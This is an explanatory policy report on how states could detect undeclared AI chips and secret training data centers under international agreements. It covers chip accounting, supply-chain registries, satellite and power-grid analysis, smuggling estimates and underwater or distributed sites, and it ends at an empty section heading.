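# Detecting Undeclared AI Compute and Secret Training Data Centers Under International Agreements

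## Why hidden compute is hard to rule out

An international agreement to limit AI development would bind states that don't trust each other, and a state could break it by keeping AI chips or whole data centers that it never reported. Suppose a state gives its rival a list of forty data centers, with the address and chip count of each, and inspectors visit all forty and find that the counts match. The rival still has to determine whether the state has any data centers that it left off the list.

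Proposals for international AI agreements usually center on compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run AI models and the processing capacity they supply. Data and code matter too, but they are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. For that reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) considers compute the easiest of the three to control. The report acknowledges, however, that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement might also have to cover those cards or limit what they can do.

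Harack and colleagues call the state that checks compliance the Verifier and the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover. In a treaty between equals, each state plays both roles. A declaration is the Prover's own report of its compute. The agreement would set a compute threshold, above which a state must declare its compute or accept monitoring. Undeclared compute is any compute that a state had to report but did not. Harack and colleagues assume that the Prover wants to look compliant but will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

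A Verifier can look for cheating unilaterally, using its own means such as satellites and spies, or cooperatively, with the Prover making declarations or admitting inspectors. How much a Verifier can detect alone depends on what it is looking for. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. By contrast, a state can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, and Harack and colleagues see no robust way to limit their creation. AI compute falls somewhere between, because a large data center is a conspicuous building with a heavy power supply, but its chips are small enough to move by truck.

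States have sometimes accepted treaties without being able to rule out secret violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. They worried more about chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was delayed for decades until the verification problem was solved. Harack and colleagues expect AI to resemble the chemical case if governments come to see it as decisive for their security, since a state that keeps its promise could then lose badly to one that doesn't.

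### Proving a negative

Harack and colleagues describe the Verifier's problem as an "asymmetric burden of proof". Showing that something exists is often easy. A state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but a state without them has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Similarly, the Prover can open a declared data center to inspection, but it can't demonstrate in the same way that it has no other sites.

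An honest state has trouble proving that it has no hidden data centers, just as its rivals have trouble checking. A state that declares all forty of its data centers and a state that declares forty of its forty-one can submit the same list, welcome the same inspectors and pass the same checks. The honest state can also point to domestic laws against unreported data centers, and even to a record of prosecutions under them. That evidence helps only a little, because a government that enforces such a law against its companies may be running a secret project of its own. Many of the most important promises would also be promises not to do something. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a state that wants to show it isn't building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people.

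One way to prove that a country has no hidden data centers is to check every place they could be. In a large country, that would mean opening every warehouse, factory and military base, which no government would allow. A refusal would be weak evidence of hidden compute, because some refusals would have other motives. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security services worked, and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime.

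The two main reports on AI verification differ somewhat on how serious this problem is for compute. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist revealing the locations of all their chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, are less concerned. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that a list of data centers reveals much less than the models and code running inside them would. The Cold War precedent is encouraging, but it concerns sites that both governments had already agreed to disclose, so it is little evidence of how either would have responded to a request to inspect other sites.

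Verification cannot provide certainty, and past treaties did without it. In 1988 testimony on a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, US Secretary of State George Shultz said that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he still judged the treaty's layers of checks good enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifying party might accept being 90% sure.

### Three ways to narrow the doubt

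Harack and colleagues give three responses to the asymmetry. The most basic is to build the checks around declarations, which turn an open-ended question about a whole country into a limited number of concrete claims that inspectors can test. Declarations also make any unlisted site above the compute threshold a breach, whatever it is running. Without them, a Verifier that discovers an unknown data center has to work out what its chips are doing, which is hard even with substantial access to data on how the hardware is used.

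Alongside those checks, the Verifier searches for omissions and inconsistencies. Unilateral means are most useful in this search. Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence agencies can't reliably follow the computations inside a rival's data centers, but can show broadly what a state is building, including its investments in compute and power. The search also discourages secret sites, because a government deciding whether to build one has to consider the chance that somebody notices. A moderate chance may be enough to deter some governments.

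The remaining response uses the fact that the supply of chips is finite. If a state could have obtained at most N chips, and the Verifier has accounted for A of them, at most N − A can still be hidden. Every chip that inspectors locate in a declared data center, or confirm as destroyed, lowers that maximum. Chip accounting applies this principle by comparing the chips known to exist with those located, retired or destroyed. It is the only one of these responses that caps the hidden stock without anyone having to find a hidden site.

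The weak point is the estimate of N, the total number of chips a state has acquired. Suppose the Verifier's best estimate is one million, but the true figure could be 5% higher. If inspectors account for 950,000 chips, the state could be hiding as many as 100,000. If it then produces another 50,000 for inspection, the maximum falls to 50,000. More visits to declared sites can't reduce it further, because the rest comes from uncertainty about N. A 5% error also grows in absolute terms as the total stock grows, so the same quality of record-keeping leaves room for a larger secret data center each year.

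Secret chip production would make hidden compute even harder to rule out, since chips from an unknown factory are never counted. Harack and colleagues concede that this could mislead the Verifier. But they argue that the Verifier can still estimate roughly how large a hidden production line might be, because money and engineers that a country commits to its known factories are not available for secret ones. That seems right, though a rough estimate of the possible error provides much less assurance than a count.

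### Known sites and unknown sites

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a Prover could do undeclared AI work. It could misuse a declared data center by training a forbidden model there and reporting something harmless, or it could use hidden compute, meaning a cluster of chips that it never declared. To rule out both, a verifier must account for what the declared chips are doing and also establish that no other clusters of significant size exist.

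*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports progress on detecting misuse. Its method used a facility's power meter to detect at least 96% of simulated training runs, at a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator made no attempt to disguise them. But nobody can meter a building without knowing where it is. From here on, this report covers the search for undeclared clusters, including the easily overlooked case of unreported chips inside a known data center, perhaps in a hall that inspectors never entered.

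Baker and colleagues also explain why good monitoring of declared sites can't make up for a poor search for hidden ones. A Prover that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. If a Verifier would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters, a rational cheat will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system will catch only about 30% of violations. A state could also split the violation. If the threshold for each check is 5,000 chips, it could misuse 3,000 at declared sites and hide another 3,000 elsewhere, staying under both thresholds while exceeding 5,000 in total. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, such as setting each threshold at half the overall limit.

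### How much compute would matter

The difficulty of finding hidden compute depends heavily on how much there is. Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the server, network and cooling, the total is 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts, about the average consumption of an American household.

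| Site | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 6 MW |
| 100,000 H100s | 120 to 150 MW |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 946 MW (IT equipment only) |

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026. It has more than six times the power capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s and more than 150 times that of a site with 5,000, which needs about 6 megawatts. A Verifier looking only for secret sites as large as Colossus 2 has a far easier job than one looking for 6-megawatt sites, which are small enough to pass for ordinary industrial premises. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site using the latest generation would need less than 6 megawatts to match 5,000 H100s, while a state limited to less efficient chips would need more.

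The threshold for large-scale compute use is partly a political choice. Baker and colleagues set it at thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they count chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. They argue that a much lower threshold would mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. They also suggest that a far higher one, in the hundreds of thousands of chips, might be more practical, because frontier development was already approaching that scale in early 2025. Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case by assuming that distributed training, which spreads one model over several data centers, loses little efficiency, so that small sites matter too.

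Any fixed compute threshold will become less effective over time, because better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for the same forbidden result every year, while factories keep making more chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't hold back a given capability forever. They think it should instead monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defenses before others catch up. On that view, a hidden cluster too small to match the frontier is tolerable for a while. A state that fears a particular capability, whoever has it, would find the same cluster much harder to accept.

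No agreement known to be in force in early December 2026 requires states to declare their compute or to let others search for undeclared compute. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) outlines the UK's proposed "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks on developers. The proposal names no compute limit, so it would require a search for hidden data centers only if negotiators added a limit. A treaty that capped or halted large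 training runs would require that search from the start, but such a treaty looks distant while Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation", as quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

Analysts disagree about where a Verifier should put most of its effort. Some would count chips from the factory onward and try to reduce the number that nobody can trace. Others would search for the sites themselves, which need land, power and cooling wherever a state puts them. A third group would combine intelligence with inspections, as nuclear safeguards do, and use each to direct the other.

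## The case for counting chips from the factory onward

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise governments to track AI chips rather than data centers, because a state can't fill a secret data center with chips it never obtained. By their count, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. A Verifier that recorded every chip leaving those factories would at least know how many it had to find.

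Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for data centers could replace counting chips. A state could split a training run that needs 100,000 chips across 20 sites of 5,000 each, and even if that made the run 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. They expect such a government to be able to hide each of the 20 sites, provided it has the chips. A rule aimed at data centers would also cover much that has nothing to do with AI. More than 80% of data center power went to other work when they wrote, and some data centers run classified government networks. They allow that a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. They want governments to both search for sites and count chips, but they think the chip count should be the main check.

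### Counting along the supply chain

A lithography machine prints circuits onto a silicon wafer. For the most advanced chips it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. A Verifier could keep a list of where each EUV machine is and whether it is running. The list would show how much a country could produce, which is less useful than knowing how much it did produce. It would also miss chips made on older machines, such as the AI chips that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has made for Huawei.

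The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the computing. Most of its wafers have nothing to do with AI, so inspectors counting them would also need to know which design each one carried. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four main US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025.

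Packaging is a better place to count. At this step, TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to mount the logic and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The same four designers take 80 to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS output, and hardly anything except AI chips is made with it. A finished package is therefore nearly a finished AI chip, and an inspector could register each one before it left the plant.

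High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A Verifier would use their sales records mainly to cross-check chip registrations. If a designer buys enough memory for 1.2 million chips and registers one million, it has to explain where the rest of the memory went. Memory sales can also point to chip production elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed that market. At eight stacks per chip, as in some large recent designs, that would supply about 875,000 chips, which a Chinese packaging plant could assemble without TSMC.

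Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, combine these steps into one regime. Monitors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, states presume that any transfer outside the regime is forbidden, and a factory that monitors can't track has to stop production. They judge this technically sufficient today, since in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of plants. They don't address the politics, which favor the United States. The main choke points are there and in three of its partners, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States could learn a lot about China's imports by asking these partners, but China would have to trust the partners' counts of American chips or get its own inspectors into their factories. Harack and colleagues point out that supply chain governance would have to be international from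 the outset.

### Registries and location checks

Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which operators list the AI chips they own and the data center that houses them, and update the entry when a chip changes hands. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The sample can be fairly small. If 1% of the chips listed at a large site are missing, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Because chips can move between visits, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and controls at the perimeter.

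Counting chips requires inspectors to tell one chip from another. Otherwise an operator could show them the same rack twice, or truck chips to the next site before the inspectors arrive. A serial number is enough if nobody can swap the label. Some chips, including the H100, also hold a private key, a secret number that lets the chip sign messages with a signature that chips without the key can't forge.

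The key makes it possible to check a chip's location from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually a good deal closer. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes timing replies to several servers to narrow the position to a general area. That could show that a chip sold to a firm in Malaysia hasn't gone to Beijing, though not which building it is in.

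The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine near the server can then answer as if it were the chip. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable government, and they estimate that better ones are at least two years away. A tamper-proof enclosure fitted around existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But a technician needs physical access to a chip to install the enclosure, so it doesn't help with chips that nobody can find. Physical inspection requires permission but no new technology.

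### The balance

These records supply the numbers for chip accounting, which written out in full is:

*possible hidden chips = chips produced − chips located and verified − chips verifiably retired + secret production*

The word "verifiably" matters because a chip that a company has written off as scrap may be running somewhere else, so inspectors would want to see the remains.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that show how far the world is from being able to do this sum. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Its catalog of large data centers, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, accounted for only about 15% of the total.

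| Standard of accounting | Accounted for | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Owner identified | 15.7 million | 4.5 million |
| Facility identified | about 3 million | about 17.2 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that as a rough cap on the largest hidden cluster. That cap looks too low for a treaty, because it counts a chip as accounted for once its owner is identified, even if its location is unknown. A company could own 500,000 chips and keep 50,000 of them in a building that only its government knows about. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover which country the chips are in, and its figures often record a delivery to a server assembler rather than to the company that will run the hardware.

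A Verifier would therefore start from the larger remainder. Nearly all of those 17 million chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centers whose owners have never had a reason to publish an inventory, and honest declarations would quickly locate most of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but the figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google designs, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their capacity at 2 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would count physical chips, but the treaty would limit computing capacity, so the registry would have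 to record the model of every chip.

The total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is also out of date, since it appears to describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since reported that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would exceed 50 million by the end of 2026.

A 1% error in a count of 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for two secret clusters of 100,000. In a count of 50 million, it is enough for five. Public estimates are much less precise than that. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the data leave out smaller manufacturers and don't subtract retired chips. Manufacturers' shipping records should be much more accurate, and a treaty could give the Verifier access to them, but it is uncertain whether they would be accurate to within 1% across every maker and several years of past sales.

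### Smuggling

Export controls have given some idea of how well chips stay where their sellers send them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They extrapolated from known cases by modeling two smuggling routes, breaking each into factors such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sold in a year, and taking ranges for those factors from press reports.

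Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first takes the almost 300,000 described in indictments and press investigations and scales that up, assuming that perhaps a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by their likely volumes. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are close enough to be mildly reassuring, although the methods share some of the same cases.

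In the largest prosecution that Epoch AI lists, the US Department of Justice accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China. Another case closely resembles chip accounting on a small scale. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 when it went through the company's sites. Comparing the two counts shows that about 50,000 processors are missing, but not where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone to China.

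A defender of chip tracking can answer that all this happened without a registry. The US agency responsible had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and the law gave exporters little reason to learn where their chips ended up. Grunewald and Fist describe a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data center to house 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia sent inspectors, then shipped them to China weeks later. A smuggler can get past a single visit this way, but would find it much harder to get past weekly location checks.

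Smuggling also does not change the worldwide count of chips. A smuggled Nvidia chip still came out of a known factory, so a complete registry would list it as produced and now missing. But the Verifier could no longer say which country has it. That is a serious problem in a treaty between two states, especially if the government that should be stopping the smugglers is buying from them.

### Domestic and secret production

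Uncounted production is a worse problem than smuggling, and China is the current example. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated performance. Outsiders know Huawei's output only roughly. Epoch AI takes its volumes from third-party analysts, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats public data on Chinese AI computing systems as a lower bound. Epoch AI's figures for China's share of world AI compute range from just over 5%, based on who owned the chips at the end of 2025, to about 10%, based on customs records and domestic production since 2022. These figures measure somewhat different things, but a Verifier would need a much more precise estimate than either.

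Chips have leaked from TSMC itself. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that it made 2 to 3 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon, for Huawei's Ascend chips. After packaging failures, those could yield 750,000 to 1.125 million finished processors. A count at the factory would have included the dies, but someone would also have had to check who was really buying them.

Large chip factories are hard to hide. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies can't yet make AI chips at scale because export controls deny them the equipment. CNAS (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even in the open. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible today. They expect that to change if much smaller amounts of compute become dangerous, but such a factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

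That seems right about secret factories, but it is less reassuring about known ones, where a state could misreport output. Many of the dies on a wafer don't work. If a plant started enough silicon for a million chips and reported that 50% worked when the true figure was 60%, it would have 100,000 undeclared chips. Inspectors could catch this by counting the scrapped dies and comparing output with memory purchases, but they would need to be inside the plant almost permanently, and China would have to let them in.

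### The chips already sold

Even a perfect registry would miss chips sold before it existed. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of these chips already existed in 2024 and that they knew of no central record of them. Because few companies make the chips, sales records could show where many of them went, and whistleblowers might help locate more. Governments could also start tracking chips before any treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the resale of H100s and requiring large compute providers to report where their AI data centers are.

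A hidden cluster of old chips can become more capable of whatever the treaty forbids, even as it falls behind the frontier. Chip sales have grown so fast that a fixed number of hidden chips becomes a smaller share of the world's stock every year, but algorithms also improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

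If the tracking of new chips works, this old stock becomes the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that once every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored site, the hidden supply cannot grow. A state can then hide at most what it failed to declare on the first day, and that number falls as chips wear out or inspectors find them. The starting date matters a great deal because the world's stock is growing. If 5% of it is untraceable when the count begins, that is 1 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million, or 2.5 million out of 50 million. Better tracking at the factory will not recover these chips, so somebody has to find the buildings they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten think that search is the part of the system most likely to fail as smaller clusters come to matter.

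## The case for searching for the sites

A search for data centers could find chips that any count would miss. Whether a state bought its hidden chips years ago, smuggled them in or made them in secret, they draw power and give off heat once they are running. A site with 100,000 H100s needs a lot of cooling equipment, a large grid connection or its own power plant, and many months of construction. A Verifier can look for most of this by satellite without anyone's permission.

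Commercial analysts already map data centers in countries that publish little about them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity above 24 gigawatts. Several of the largest owners have never been listed on a stock exchange, so they publish few accounts. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, which suggests that outsiders had poorly understood even the data centers that nobody was hiding.

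### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch AI uses public sources and earlier research to identify where a large site might be, then checks the details against permits, company documents and satellite images. In the images, analysts look for two kinds of cooling equipment. Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, have large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many smaller fans.

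The type, size and number of these units indicate how much heat the site can shed, and therefore how much power it can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, so a site using 130 megawatts has about 100 megawatts of servers and networking. Analysts then estimate computing capacity from what they know about the chips the owner could have installed and their efficiency.

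Epoch AI applied this method to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so the analysts judged that those buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough to support 286 megawatts of computing hardware.

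The images also indicated which buildings were running. One showed water vapor over a cooling tower, and another showed colored smears on the fans, which meant that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, so a rival watching the site would have had about 20 months' warning. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

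Satellite images could not show the chips, so the analysts inferred their numbers from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the district. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

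Such a wide interval would be a serious problem for a treaty that limited the compute at each declared site. It matters less in a search for undeclared sites, because even at the bottom of the range Horinger has seven times the capacity of a 5,000-chip site. It is harder to say whether anyone would have found Horinger if Huawei had wanted to hide it, since construction there began with an official ceremony.

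### Finding a site from orbit

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared public statements with satellite images of two large sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August.

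The other site was xAI's original Colossus data center in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there in spring 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints and a new permit for 15, a satellite image from October showed 12. Comparing the number of turbines with the number permitted is close to what a treaty inspector would do. Estimates of power were much less precise. Epoch AI's method gave Colossus between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

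Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing infrastructure, were more skeptical in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation agrees that cameras can't see indoor hardware, but it argues that imagery is still useful for checking on construction and broadly estimating capacity. Heim and Pilz's objection is strongest for declared sites, where a Verifier wants to confirm a number. At an undeclared site, it may be enough to establish that a large data center is there.

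The Federation itself considers satellite photographs poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. Some Amazon designs may show no clear cooling equipment, and a small data center can occupy part of an existing building. If software scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to rule out.

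Satellites are much more useful when something else has narrowed the search. If an informant names a building, analysts can check archived images from the months before it had a roof. The Federation notes that the foundations sometimes show how the owner planned to arrange the server racks. New substations and cooling units also suggest a data center, while a building ringed with loading bays is probably a warehouse.

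Thermal cameras may help too. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* includes a thermal image in which a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, stands out. SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 meters, in March 2026, and the Federation expects images that sharp to show useful features of data centers. Heat alone is limited evidence of an AI data center, though, because crypto mines also run hot all day.

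### Checking the power supply

Harack and colleagues propose comparing data from a country's power grid with its declarations. The Verifier would look for large loads and match each one to a declared data center or another known user. A data center's load stays high and fairly flat overnight, unlike that of a factory that closes at night. If a supposed furniture warehouse drew 30 megawatts at three in the morning, the Prover would have to explain why.

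Many honest businesses also draw power steadily, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, totaling about 10,000 megawatts of capacity. Grid data would therefore produce a list of sites to examine more closely. Combining that list with satellite images would shorten it, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

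Governments would have good reasons to refuse to share detailed grid data, which could reveal where military bases and weapons factories are, when they are busy, and which substations an enemy should attack first. Companies would worry about rivals using the data to work out their production. A state might agree to share data on only the largest loads, or to let inspectors consult the records without copying them, but the Verifier would still depend on the Prover not to falsify the data. Grid data would also miss a site with its own generators, though generators can be conspicuous, as the turbines at Colossus were.

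Power data are better for locating a data center than for policing it, because even excellent data can't establish how much computing a site does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) analyzed a case in which a perfect meter is attached to a known machine whose operator is trying to cheat. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some number formats let a chip do more operations per second and use less energy for each one.

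### Sites under water and underground

Seawater provides free cooling, and satellites can't photograph a data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Such a cluster would be far larger than existing underwater data centers. It would draw at least 150 megawatts, more than 600 times the 240 kilowatts drawn by Microsoft's best-known experiment, which sat off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020.

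All that heat goes into the water, so the obvious approach is to look for a warm patch. Teague and colleagues calculate the effect in calm water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet. They assume a cluster 300 meters wide in water 35 meters deep, with a current of half a centimeter per second. About 52.5 cubic meters of water then flow past every second, and warming one cubic meter by one degree takes 4.18 megajoules:

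*warming = 150 MW ÷ (52.5 m³/s × 4.18 MJ per m³ per °C) ≈ 0.68 °C*

Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the steadier ocean basins, so the warm patch would stand out somewhat. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, the same calculation gives about 2.4 °C of warming. In open coastal water the patch disappears, because even on assumptions that favor the searcher, a current of 0.17 meters per second is enough to keep the warming below 0.3 °C, and coastal currents are usually faster.

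Listening is a little more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The sensor would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometers from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the Verifier would still need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

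Construction offers better clues. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a cluster would need. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped broadcasting. The sealed steel hulls would probably come from a few large shipyards, which satellites can also watch. A cluster finished before the treaty began would escape this surveillance, but it would still need repairs.

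Those repairs may be the biggest obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. A state could install many spares, but that would be expensive and slow. Teague and colleagues expect ships to return for maintenance often enough for satellites to detect them.

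They conclude that a state would be more likely to put a secret data center underground, or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building. Construction on land attracts less attention than a fleet of specialized ships, and technicians can reach the hardware. But such a site may be easier to detect once it is running.

A data center is hard to disguise as another kind of industrial building because it needs so much cooling for its size. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs the kind of cooling plant that usually serves a much bigger building. According to US survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. Underground sites require excavation and must still release their heat.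 Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

### Twenty small sites

Scher and Thiergart raise the main objection to relying on a search, which is that distributed training could let twenty sites of 5,000 chips replace one of 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, so none would stand out in satellite images.

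Whether a training run can be split across sites depends on how much data the sites must exchange. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, which favors putting them in one place with very fast connections. In low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes, so they send each other far less data. Harack and colleagues assume that little efficiency is lost. That is a cautious basis for a treaty, but it doesn't show how well a secret network would perform.

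According to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the infrastructure vendor Introl, a Chinese network meant to make the distance between data centers matter less began operating in December 2025. It links 40 cities and is claimed to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. If that held for the largest training runs, spreading them across many sites would add almost no computing time. But this is a promotional figure for a purpose-built public network with 34,175 miles of optical fiber, so it would be unwise to assume that twenty secret sites could match it.

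Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which suggests that concentrating compute at one site still has advantages. But companies might choose large sites for cheaper power or simpler management, and a government evading a treaty would accept expense and difficulty that a company wouldn't.

Dispersal is also risky for the evading state because every additional site gives the Verifier another chance of discovery. If each of twenty sites had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the Verifier would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 10% each, that rises to 88%. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that hid one site well would probably hide the others the same way. But once the Verifier found one site, that similarity would help it find the others, because analysts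 would know what to look for.

Less efficient chips also make small sites harder to hide. On Epoch AI's figures, Horinger's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. With similar hardware, a site with the capacity of 5,000 H100s would need more than 10 megawatts, before counting the cooling. A state with the newest Nvidia chips could stay well below 6 megawatts for the same capacity.

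### How small a site can satellites find?

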